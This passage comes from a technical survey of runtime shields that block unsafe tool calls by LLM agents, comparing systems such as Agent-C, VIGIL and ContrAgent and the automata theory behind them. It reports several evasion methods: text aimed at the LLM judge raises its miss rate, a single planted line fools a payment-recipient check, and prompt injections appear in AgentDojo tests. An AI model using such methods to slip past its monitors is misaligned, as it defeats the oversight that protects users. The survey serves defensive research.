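The first gate prevented most attacks, but it blocked 78% of calls, and blocking that many at random would also prevent many attacks. In the office tasks, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack succeeded there even without a gate. The lighter gate had no statistically significant overall effect on attacks.

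Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of .92 on the banking items in the static test, although there were only 25 of them. In the closed loop, its strictest setting blocked 35% of banking calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144. A lower threshold might have stopped more.

Ray repeated 389 of the episodes and compared each one with and without the 3-billion-parameter gate. The gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. He attributes these five to the agent changing course after a block. Some may be random variation, because successful attacks on the ungated agent fell from 45 to 38 when he repeated the same episodes.

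### When someone wants the shield to misread

Calibration assumes that future violations resemble past ones, and an attacker can break this assumption. In Ray's tests, text aimed at the judge raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. By his Theorem 5, if an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the risk limit for a run of H steps rises from δ to δ + Hη. A designer can compensate by calibrating to the stricter target δ/H − η, but only if η is below δ/H. For a 5% limit over 20 steps, η would have to be below 0.25 percentage points. Testing particular texts can show that η is large but can't prove that it is small.

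Rules with exact letters, such as a spending cap, don't depend on the judge, so text aimed at it has no effect on them. They are still vulnerable if an attacker can write the data from which the shield derives a letter. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested a rule that flags payments to unknown recipients, where "known" means the recipient appeared earlier in a structured account record. A single planted line made the check accept 94% of the payments it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then changed the check to count a recipient as known only if the name came from the response to a lookup the agent had issued itself. After the change, none of the planted lines they tested worked, and the rule flagged as many real attacks as before. The new check still fails if the attacker can forge a lookup or controls the tool that answers it.

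## How well do such shields work on language-model agents?

In published tests, shields with exact rules stop nearly all violations of those rules, often without reducing the number of tasks the agent completes. Most of these results come from the shields' own developers, who knew the benchmarks' rules in advance. The results are therefore stronger evidence that shields can enforce the rules they are given than that organisations will write the right rules.

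### How the systems check a call

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, builds rules from templates such as "before" and "after". For example, one rule for an online shop lets the agent open an order only if it has already successfully looked up a customer by email and that customer owns the order. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C combines the trace so far, the new call and the rules into a first-order logic formula, which can make statements about all events and their data. A solver then checks whether some continuation of the trace would satisfy the formula. If the solver finds none, or returns no answer within two minutes, Agent-C rejects the call.

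When Agent-C rejects a call from an open-weight model, it deletes the call's text and has the model continue from that point. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. After repeated failures, it inserts a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

VIGIL, by Li and colleagues, enforces the written instructions in "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for agents. It converts the run into a list of events, each with named arguments, outputs and a success or failure status. It has six rule templates, including "never", "only after" and "followed within a fixed number of events". For each rule, one solver query tests whether the recorded facts contradict it. If they do, the solver returns a smallest set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the event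 at fault. The runtime blocks the call, and the organisation can stop the run, ask the user or go back to a checkpoint.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, whose rules each have two parts written in temporal logic over finite traces. The assumption states what the environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and the guarantee states what the agent must then do, such as keep refunds within the authorised limit. ContrAgent blocks any event that would permanently violate either part. It can also redirect the call or alert a human, and its message to the model can name the missing step.

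ContrAgent rewrites each formula after every event, using the progression method described in the section on refusing actions. It reports a violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false". But a simplifier may not reduce every impossible formula to "false", for example "an erase eventually comes, and no erase ever comes". By the time ContrAgent reported the violation, the action that made it unavoidable would already have taken effect.

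Each AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger event, some conditions and a response. The system tests the conditions when the agent proposes the trigger event. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, which has no rule language of its own and instead connects existing monitors to an agent. It gives each monitor its own view of the events and combines their verdicts.

Two other systems base their decisions on probabilities: ShieldAgent, which uses weighted rules, and ProbGuard. ProbGuard, first published by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues in 2025, uses recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each transition. It estimates how likely the current run is to become unsafe and intervenes if the risk exceeds a threshold. It can therefore act before a violation, but it can also interrupt a run that would have complied.

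Agent-C, VIGIL and ContrAgent check the trace for violations, but none of them computes a winning region. With only the read-approve-send rule, all three would let the office assistant read a record while automatic forwarding is on, because the mail server might not send it. The designer would have to add a rule against such reads by hand.

### After a block

A shield must not treat a blocked action as having happened. If the read-approve-send automaton moved to "violated" after a blocked send, it would stay there and the shield would block every later action. ContrAgent avoids this by removing the rejected call from its trace. Ferrando recommends keeping rejected attempts in the audit log but deciding new requests based on the actions that took effect.

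Ferrando's proof that blocking prevents violations also requires the system to handle one action at a time. If the office assistant proposes a read and a send at once, and the shield checks both from the clean state, it allows both, and the send may take effect after the read. To prevent this, the shield has to finish processing the read before it checks the send.

### Which rules fit into a finite automaton?

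None of the five systems with exact rules guarantees that every rule can be expressed as a finite automaton over a fixed alphabet. The table shows, for each system, what determines whether its rules can be.

| System | Could its rules become finite automata? | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | only if they don't compare data from different calls | "before" and "after" can require matching arguments |
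| VIGIL | only without shared variables, and after someone fixes the alphabet | a variable can link values in two events |
| ContrAgent | the formulas can, but some predicates need unlimited memory | predicates can refer to stored values |
| AgenticRV | depends on the monitor | it accepts monitors with any set of states |
| AgentSpec | yes, if the conditions test only the proposed call | conditions can refer to the execution context |
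| ShieldAgent | yes, if its predicates come from a fixed list | weights combine finitely many truth values |
| ProbGuard | yes, for a fixed chain with finitely many states | the risk depends on the current state |

An Agent-C rule can require the agent to open a file before reading it. The shield must then track which files the agent has opened. With n files there are 2^n possible sets, and any two of them differ on whether the agent may read some file, so the shield needs a separate state for each set. Since n has no upper limit, no finite automaton is enough. The rule "never delete /root" is easier to enforce because it needs only two letters, which the labelling function can choose between by comparing the path with a constant. The shop's refund rule also needs only two letters, because the shop's database stores the original payment method and Agent-C queries it to check whether the refund's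 payment method matches.

VIGIL's rule "validate a file before using it" has the same problem as the rule about opening files. Rules without a shared variable need only a few states, plus a countdown if they have a deadline. VIGIL also takes its vocabulary from the actions and values that occur in each run, so someone would have to choose a fixed list of event types before building a finite recogniser. The solver can check a finished run because it contains finitely many values, but the formula grows with the run.

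ContrAgent's formulas can all become finite automata whose letters record which predicates are true, but some predicates rely on memory outside the automaton. "At most two transfers" uses an external counter, which four states could replace (zero, one, two and more than two transfers). The defence against planted instructions is harder to replace with states because it checks whether a recipient's name appeared in any earlier tool output, which requires a record of names from all of that text. The automaton stays finite only because the labelling function stores this record.

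Ferrando tested AgenticRV with a rule that allows a repair only if an approval occurred within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. A finite automaton has to track at most seven possible ages for the approval and four for the checkpoint (counting "too old or never" as an age), or 28 combinations. Another rule requires a separate approval for each incident. Each incident needs only two states, "approved" and "not approved", but the number of incidents is unlimited.

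An AgentSpec rule that tests only the proposed call needs no memory. If a rule's condition searches the earlier context, the memory the rule needs depends on what the condition searches for, as with ContrAgent's predicates.

The systems with probabilistic verdicts are easier to make finite. In ShieldAgent, each temporal-logic rule over a fixed list of predicates has an automaton, and a table can store which combinations of results pass the threshold. In ProbGuard, a table can store the risk of each state. However, the resulting automaton recognises the runs that avoid high-risk states, which may differ from the runs that obey the written rule. The risks are also estimated from one agent's recorded runs, so they can be wrong if the model changes.

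### Tests on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They wrote the benchmark's policies as Agent-C rules. The next table gives results for ordinary tasks, first without Agent-C and then with it.

| Model and tasks | Obeyed the rules | Obeyed the rules and completed the task |
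|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |

Agent-C's correctness theorem predicts the 100% figures, because the system never releases a call that makes a violation unavoidable. The theorem covers complete runs only if they end safely, and a run can instead end in an error state with a required action still missing.

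The last column is more informative, but it counts a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules. Unguarded Qwen3-32B obeyed them in 38% of retail tasks, so its retail score in that column could not exceed 38%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from better compliance alone. The two frontier models gained only 1.5 to 5 percentage points.

The shield made a bigger difference under attack. On 17 adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in 29% of runs without a shield and in none with Agent-C. The paper's summary gives the model's compliance without a shield as 77.4%. This matches the average over all ordinary and adversarial tasks, so the model obeyed the rules more often than that with ordinary customers.

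Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which has tasks from seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks per area.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
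| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The prompt made the agent too cautious, especially when the procedures were long. It completed 87% of permitted tasks when there were one or two constraints, but only 18% when there were ten or more. With ContrAgent, it completed at least 77% at every length. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. But the agent's completion rate on permitted tasks with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a shield can't make a weak agent more capable.

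The same rules did less well in a second test, where ContrAgent detected about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models. It detected only 55% of the 95 unsafe runs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the live result implies that it prevented nearly all of that model's violations. Differences in tasks or scoring may explain the gap, but it is a reason to be careful with the 98% figure. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules absent from their library, since correcting the most influential predicate raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and Liu work for Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

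### Tests on recorded runs

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with other systems on 152 recorded runs of agents using skills. They labelled 72 of the runs as violations and 80 as harmless.

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which lists permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The selection of runs probably favours VIGIL. Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the trace, and a trace checker handles such violations best. They also wrote the rules for AgentSpec and Progent, and gave neither system VIGIL's memory of earlier events. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and the language-model judge performed almost equally well. The runs were recordings, so the test didn't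 measure how VIGIL affects task success.

Li and colleagues then ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of them. In one case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was out of date, but the agent continued after the version check failed. Li and colleagues don't report how many violations VIGIL missed.

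Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. However, it identified legitimate recipients from each benchmark task's list of expected actions, which a real deployment would rarely have. A version with rules based on the recorded attacks reduced the share to 1.7%, but they tested it on those same attacks.

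On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded runs, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe runs, and 97% of its alerts were correct. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which also used 571 recorded runs, found only 24% of the unsafe ones with rules about types of action. If these are the same runs, the choice of rules greatly affects how many unsafe runs are found. ContrAgent's rules came from the benchmark's own list of risks, so they may work less well elsewhere.

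The evaluation of AgenticRV mainly tests whether its parts work together. Ferrando used 34 scripted tool requests, six of them unsafe. Two unsafe requests got through with only the monitor for approvals and checkpoints, and two got through with only the monitor for the content and destination of reports. Together, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and no safe ones. A language model chose the actions in only four further runs, too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

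AgentSpec is the only one of these systems that two other groups tested, each comparing it with a system of their own. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-32B, it achieved 84% compliance on retail tasks and 79% on airline tasks. It completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C (39% compared with 36%). None of the four papers tests ShieldAgent or ProbGuard on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether a probabilistic verdict is better or worse in practice.

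### Cost in time

The published times measure different things on different computers, so they only allow a rough comparison.

| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B | 480 s, up from 333 s |
| VIGIL | a complete check of one run | 4.4 s |
| ContrAgent | the check of one AgentDojo call | 0.16 ms |
| AgenticRV | a tool call with one monitor that answers immediately | 0.57 ms, up from 0.30 ms |

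Language models account for most of VIGIL's running time. Translating the policy takes 4.1 seconds, while the solver takes about 0.3 seconds. An organisation could save most of this time by translating each policy once and storing the result. ContrAgent's check is fast because it uses only the remaining formula and the stored values, so the time it takes doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

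Agent-C is more efficient when it regenerates part of a call than when it prompts the model again. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, prompting again raised the average output from 359 to 600 tokens and lowered task success from 42% to 37%. Users of commercial models have to use prompting again.

### From written policies to formal rules

Someone has to translate a written policy before any of these exact checks can run. A language model can produce a first draft. ContrAgent has the model write a temporal-logic formula with placeholders, which a fixed procedure replaces with predicates from a list. The system then translates the formula back into English for a human to review. ShieldAgent also starts from policy documents, whereas ProbGuard learns its chain from past behaviour. For AgenticRV, the developer supplies the rules and the code that prepares events for each monitor.

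VIGIL gives the model the policy and the vocabulary of the current run, then rejects any draft translation that uses other terms. This prevents invented tool names but not errors in meaning. One policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. The prompt also contains samples of text from the run, so an attacker might be able to influence the translation. Li and colleagues don't test this.

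Translating rules through a structured intermediate form also helps. When Li and colleagues removed it, the model more often turned rules about the order of actions into bans on a single action. The share of violations found fell from 95.8% to 90.3%, and more harmless runs triggered alarms.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the Agent-C rules for the retail tasks. With these rules, Qwen3-8B achieved 100% compliance and 42% task success, the same as with the handwritten rules, although the generated rules contained extra checks. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model on one benchmark, and equal scores don't prove that the rules are equivalent. None of these papers measures how often translated rules are wrong.

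Errors can be hard to see even in a short formula. In an example by Xiao and colleagues, an agent that has read untrusted content must ask for confirmation again before it sends anything. The formula they print doesn't mention untrusted content and requires only that no send comes before the first confirmation. Let u stand for reading untrusted content, k for a confirmation and s for a send.

| Trace | English rule | Printed formula |
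|---|---|---|
| k u s | violated | obeyed |
| s | obeyed | violated |

The formula is too weak in one case and too strict in another. The mistake may be only in the printed example. The correct rule is the read-approve-send rule with u in place of r and k in place of a.

If two people translate the policy independently, the counterexamples described in the section on finite algebras can reveal such a mistake. ContrAgent's own analysis checks for contradictions between rules. It would not reveal this mistake, because the printed formula is consistent.

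### When the written rule is the problem

A high compliance score shows only that an agent obeyed the rules, which may be unimportant or incomplete. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs from τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark, against 37 rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area. When each attempt also had to obey every rule, that share was zero in all three areas.

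Almost all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the combined score rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three areas. An organisation might not care about this rule, or might need it for a technical reason, but the compliance score gives it the same weight as a rule against unauthorised refunds.

Rules can also be missing. Li and colleagues found an NVIDIA skill that set no limit on retries, so the agent kept submitting new jobs to expensive graphics processors after failed evaluations. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. A shield that enforced only the skill's written instructions would have allowed all of those jobs.

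## Which long-horizon rules need more than finite memory?

A finite recogniser is enough for a safety rule exactly when the possible histories fall into finitely many classes, with every history in a class having the same permitted futures. Some ordinary rules about balances, recipients and delegated tasks don't meet this condition, so a shield for them needs a counter, a list of names or a stack. These usually take little compute to run, but analysing the rule in advance can be impossible.

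### Histories with the same future

Two finite traces u and v are equivalent for a rule if, for every finite continuation w, uw is a good prefix exactly when vw is. *The genus of regular languages* (2013) calls w a distinguishing extension if only one of uw and vw is a good prefix. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the good prefixes exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes. The classes are then the states of the smallest such automaton.

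Two traces that lead an automaton to the same state are equivalent, so if an automaton has N states, there are at most N classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as states, because adding the same letter to two equivalent traces gives two equivalent traces. Good prefixes completely determine a safety property, so it can be checked with finite memory exactly when there are finitely many classes.

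The rule "never more sends than approvals so far" has infinitely many classes. Here a^n means n approvals in a row, and s^n means n sends in a row. For any m < n, the trace a^n s^n obeys the rule but a^m s^n breaks it, so a^m and a^n are in different classes.

A shield with N states must end up in the same state after two of the N + 1 traces a^0, a^1, …, a^N. Call them a^i and a^j, with i < j. If the agent then proposes j sends, the shield makes the same decisions in both runs. Either it allows all j sends, and the first run breaks the rule, or it blocks a compliant send in the second run. A designer who would rather block compliant sends than allow unapproved ones can cap the number of unused approvals the shield stores. With a cap of 50, for example, the shield never allows an unapproved send, but once it has stored 50 approvals, it ignores new ones until the agent uses one.

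### Finite, but large

A cap is easier to track than a balance because the count can stop at the cap. The automaton for "at most c sends" needs c + 2 states, one for each count from 0 to c and one for a violation. If each recipient has a separate cap, the numbers of possible counts multiply. A cap of 3 for each of 5 recipients needs 4^5 + 1 = 1,025 states. The same cap for 20 recipients needs about 10^12 states, although 20 two-bit counters can store the same counts.

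Sliding windows also produce many states. To enforce the rule "at most 5 flagged actions in any 100 steps", a direct monitor stores which of the last 99 steps were flagged, and about 75.4 million such records contain at most five flags. Few of these records are equivalent. For example, a single flag from 99 steps ago is equivalent to no flag, because it expires before the agent can take five more flagged actions. Merging all equivalent records still leaves 75,287,520 classes of good prefixes. A program can instead store the ages of the last five flagged actions in 35 bits.

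The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the window. Suppose an approval permits a send exactly 100 steps later and at no other time. The shield must record which of the last 100 steps were approvals, which takes at least 2^100 states. *Nondeterministic Automata and JSL-dfas* (2020) gives the general example of words whose (n + 1)th letter from the end is *a*. A nondeterministic automaton with n + 2 states recognises them, but the smallest deterministic one has 2^(n+1) states.

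| Rule | States | Bits for the good states |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 sends | 1,002 | 10 |
| At most 3 sends to each of 5 recipients | 1,025 | 10 |
| At most 3 sends to each of 20 recipients | about 10^12 | 40 |
| At most 5 flagged actions in any 100 steps | about 75 million | 27 |
| Sends only 100 steps after an approval | about 10^30 | 100 |

A shield can run all of these rules with a few bytes of memory. The number of states matters before deployment because the algorithm that computes winning regions has to visit every state. If the agent alone decides when to send, the designer can avoid multiplying the counters' state counts by enforcing each counter separately and blocking an action when any counter forbids it.

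### Unlimited names and nested tasks

Suppose the assistant may write only to people whom a manager has approved by name, and there is no limit on the number of people. Then no finite alphabet has a letter for each person, and the set of approved people can grow without limit. Other rules, such as "only the user who logged in last may open records", have only the first problem. The shield has to store just one name at a time, but that name may be any of infinitely many.

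Delegation causes a different difficulty. Suppose an agent can start subtasks, which can start their own subtasks, and each task is either restricted or unrestricted. The agent may not send anything while the current task is restricted. When a subtask finishes, the permissions of the task that started it apply again.

After n nested delegations, there are 2^n possible sequences of restricted and unrestricted tasks, and no two are equivalent. If the agent finishes subtasks until it reaches a level where two sequences differ, and then proposes a send, the rule allows the send after only one of them. A counter of open subtasks isn't enough, because it doesn't record which ones are restricted. The shield needs a stack with one bit for each open subtask. If the designer limits the depth to 20, a finite automaton is enough, but it needs about 2.1 million states.

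### If every run ends, is every rule finite-state?

One objection is that no agent runs forever. If a run has at most T steps and the alphabet is finite, every rule is finite-state, because there are finitely many possible traces and an automaton could have one state for each. If traces can contain arbitrary names, the length of a name must also be limited to keep the alphabet finite.

The objection is correct, but the number of states may depend on the maximum run length, T. Theorists call this growth the automaticity of a set of traces. For "never more sends than approvals", the smallest automaton that is correct for runs of up to T steps has about T/2 states, because an agent can't use more than T/2 approvals in T steps. A run of a million steps needs about 500,000 states, or a 19-bit counter.

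A finite recogniser for the delegation rule needs at least 2^(T/2) states to handle runs of T steps. For runs of 100 steps, that is about 10^15 states, although a stack of 50 bits can replace them. For any rule over a finite alphabet, the number of states needed grows at most exponentially with T, because the number of traces grows exponentially.

The designer would also have to choose T in advance and build a new automaton for every longer run, whereas the same program with a counter or a stack works for runs of any length. *A theory of register monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) points out that monitoring software in practice already uses unbounded memory. The paper models this software as an automaton with integer registers that executes only a bounded number of instructions between two events.

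### Registers for names

A register automaton is a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers, each of which can store one data value, such as a user's name. It can compare an incoming value with the stored ones, but only for equality. Kaminski and Francez introduced the model in 1994. The login rule needs only one register. The automaton stores the user's name at login and allows a request to open a record only if the request carries the same name.

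No fixed number of registers is enough to track the list of approved people. Suppose the shield has k registers and a manager approves k + 1 people. At least one approved name is then missing from the registers. If the agent proposes to write to that person, the name differs from every stored one, just as a stranger's name would. A deterministic automaton takes the same transition in both cases, so it either blocks an approved message or allows a forbidden one.

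*Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (2012) applies register automata to object-oriented programs, which can create any number of objects during a run. Its TOPL automata can express the same properties as register automata but are better suited to describing programs. In 2025, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues published an algorithm that computes monitors from a logic with data. This logic is closely related to register automata with guessing, which can store a value before it appears in the trace. Fragments of the logic differ in expressive power in ways that have no parallel for finite alphabets.

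### The algebra for infinite alphabets

The rules above don't depend on particular names, so a compliant trace stays compliant if we rename all users consistently. Two states belong to the same orbit if such a renaming turns one into the other. The automaton for the login rule has a state "p is logged in" for every user p. These infinitely many states form one orbit, and the state "nobody is logged in" forms another. An automaton is orbit-finite if its states fall into finitely many orbits.

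*The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (Stefański, 2021) states that the Myhill–Nerode theorem carries over to deterministic orbit-finite automata. There must then be finitely many classes of histories, up to renaming. The list of approved people still fails this test, because renaming can't turn a set of three people into a set of four.

The algebraic counterpart is an orbit-finite monoid. A monoid is a semigroup with a neutral element, which here is the value of the empty trace. For infinite alphabets, automata and algebras no longer recognise the same properties. A register automaton needs one register to enforce the rule "never write again to the first person you wrote to".

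An algebra must also give a value to a piece from the middle of the trace. Any person in that piece might be the one the agent wrote to first, so the value has to record all of them. These sets of people can have any size, so they form infinitely many orbits, and no orbit-finite monoid recognises the rule. When a log is checked in pieces, a server that holds a middle part can therefore no longer report a summary of bounded size.

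Stefański restores the equivalence by making registers single-use, meaning that the automaton erases a register's value whenever it reads it. This restriction rules out the first-recipient rule, which needs to compare the same name with every later recipient. Four definitions agree for single-use automata: automata that read the trace once from left to right, automata that can move back and forth, orbit-finite monoids, and a version of a standard logic. Without the restriction, no algorithm can decide whether a register automaton that moves back and forth accepts at least one trace.

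### Counters

A monitor that can only check whether the names in its registers are equal can't count, so counting requires an extension. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), registers hold whole numbers, which the monitor can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare. A counter is a register that the monitor can't multiply or divide. The monitor is deterministic because exactly one transition must apply to each combination of letter and register values.

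The counter machines in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) are simpler. They can add one to a counter, reset it to zero, and compare two counters. This is enough to enforce "never more sends than approvals". One counter tracks approvals and another tracks sends, and the shield allows a send only while there have been fewer sends than approvals. Neither counter has to go down because the machine can compare them, which will matter for Ray's results below.

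Ferrère and colleagues also study adders, which are registers whose values the monitor can add together. Six adders are enough to monitor every computable safety property over a finite alphabet. However, such a monitor may report a violation late, and a shield needs the verdict before the action takes effect. If the monitor has to report every violation immediately, two adders can't monitor everything that three counters can.

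### Data inside a single step

Linear temporal logic modulo theories adds data in a more limited way. Its formulas can contain statements such as "the amount is below the limit" in place of letters. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, compute shields for safety rules in this logic. In their main example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step, the agent answers with an integer y, and two rules apply:

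- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is at least 10, y may not exceed x.

Suppose x takes the values 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent answers with 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four answers are acceptable. The fifth must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because x is now 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10.

To compute the shield, an algorithm groups the possible values of x by which combinations of the statements "y is above 9" and "y is at most x" the agent can still make true. There are finitely many groups, so this produces a finite game, which the agent can win exactly when it can win the original. At run time, one component identifies the current x's group, a finite automaton selects an acceptable combination, and a solver finds a number that fits it. The solver can also look for the acceptable number closest to the one the agent proposed.

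This works for any data theory in which an algorithm can decide formulas of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …". Across 13 specifications, finding an output took 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for an earlier tool that handles only linear arithmetic over real numbers.

A designer can save computation by leaving out groups that give the agent more options than some other group. The shield stays sound but becomes stricter. In the example, it would treat x = 0 like x = 9, for which every y is either above 9 or at most x, and so would replace a harmless first answer of y = 2.

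In this approach, the letters carry unlimited data, but the memory between steps stays finite because each statement compares only values from the same step. A rule about a running total can't be expressed this way unless another program computes the total and supplies it as part of the input. The labelling function then holds the unbounded memory, as it does in ContrAgent.

### Running a rule and analysing it

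To run a monitor, we only need to determine whether one particular trace obeys its rule, whereas analysing the rule means asking whether any trace of some kind exists, such as one that the rule forbids. Saraç, in *Advancing the Theory of Quantitative Algorithmic Monitoring*, notes that checking one trace is easier and argues that monitors can therefore use more powerful formalisms.

Ray shows that the two problems can differ widely. His Theorem 6 covers rules given as an automaton with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such rule, whether it forbids at least one finite trace.

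The proof uses two-counter machines, whose programs are finite lists of numbered instructions. One type of instruction adds one to a counter and goes to another instruction. Another type checks whether a counter is zero. If it is, the machine goes to one instruction; otherwise, it subtracts one from the counter and goes to a different instruction. A final instruction halts the machine. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts.

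Ray turns any machine of this type into a rule with two letters, "tick" and "safe". The automaton's states are the machine's instructions, and each tick executes the current one. The halting instruction is the violated state. The letter "safe" leads to a state where everything is allowed from then on, so the agent always has a permitted action. A series of ticks breaks the rule exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decides whether the rule can be broken would also decide whether the machine halts.

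A shield for this rule is nevertheless easy to run. At each tick, it changes at most one counter and checks whether the next instruction is the halting one. For example, a designer could encode a program that searches for an odd perfect number and halts when it finds one. The shield would work immediately, but determining whether it will ever block a tick would also determine whether an odd perfect number exists.

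Other checks are undecidable for the same reason. A rule never fires if and only if it is equivalent to the rule that allows everything, so no algorithm can decide whether two departments' versions of such a rule agree. No algorithm can compute winning regions for these rules either, because if the environment makes the ticks, it can force a violation exactly when the machine halts. Ray's gate doesn't need a winning region because his model treats every block as safe, but a shield for a car or a mail server would.

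### Counters that leave the rule analysable

Ray's Theorem 7 describes a class of rules for which an algorithm can decide whether a violation is possible. A rule in this class may combine several monitors and is broken as soon as one of them reports a violation. The monitors may be of three kinds:

- register automata that compare names
- monitors with a separate state and counters for each key, such as a recipient
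- one monitor with a fixed list of counters for the whole run

The counters may only increase. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant. An action may read and change the counters of only one key, and no monitor may use another monitor's state. Under these conditions the problem is in PSPACE, though solving it may take exponential time.

The first step of the proof limits each counter to finitely many values. If C is the largest constant that a rule compares with a counter, all values above C have the same effect, because the counter never decreases. The algorithm can therefore replace them all with C + 1, which leaves C + 2 values. One amount may count towards several totals, as when a transfer adds to both a daily and a monthly total. The algorithm has to use the same amount for each total, or it might find a violation that no real transfer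 could cause.

The second step deals with the unlimited number of keys. If a run exceeds the cap for one recipient, it still does after we delete all actions that involve other recipients. The algorithm therefore needs to examine only one recipient, and the result holds for any number. The algorithm searches the resulting finite graph without storing all of it, since a cap of a million takes only 20 bits to write down but produces a million states.

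At run time, the shield stores each recipient's name it has seen in a sorted dictionary, along with that recipient's limited counters. With a million recipients, finding a name takes about 20 comparisons. Memory grows in proportion to the number of stored names, so it has no fixed limit, but each recipient adds only a small amount.

The class includes spending caps per recipient, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending after the user revokes permission. It also includes daily limits if a trusted clock attaches the date to each action. The recipient and the date together form the key, so each new day starts with a new counter and nothing has to be reset. A daily limit is weaker than a sliding window because an agent limited to five flagged actions per day can take five just before midnight and five just after.

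"Never more sends than approvals" is outside the class because it needs either a counter that goes down or a comparison between two counters. Ray warns that allowing such comparisons can make the analysis undecidable again, even if every counter only goes up. But algorithms can decide whether an automaton with a single stack ever reaches a violation, so they can still analyse the delegation rule. They can also analyse "never more sends than approvals", because a single counter is a special case of a stack.

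The argument about deleting other recipients also works when counters can go down, so it extends to a rule that gives every recipient a separate balance of approvals. The algorithm again has to examine only one balance. Two balances in separate monitors cause no difficulty either. Ray's undecidability proof needs two balances that control the same automaton, so that the value of one can determine what happens to the other.

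## Which requirements can no single trace settle?

Whether a message leaks a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different. The trace doesn't contain that other message, so a shield can't determine whether there was a leak even if it stores the whole trace. A shield also can't check requirements on intent or long-run averages, for other reasons.

### Hyperproperties

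Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, treat a system as the set of all traces it can produce and define a hyperproperty as the set of systems that meet a requirement. For example, a mean response time below one second in each run is an ordinary property, but a mean below one second over all runs is a hyperproperty that no ordinary property can express, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

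*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free. The slots it offers must not depend on why the user is busy at other times, since they would then leak information about those reasons.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
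| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Each offer is acceptable on its own. Together, they show that the offer depends on the reason, so an outsider who knows this pattern can infer the interview from an offer of slot 11. The requirement is that any two runs t and t′ satisfy the following condition:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

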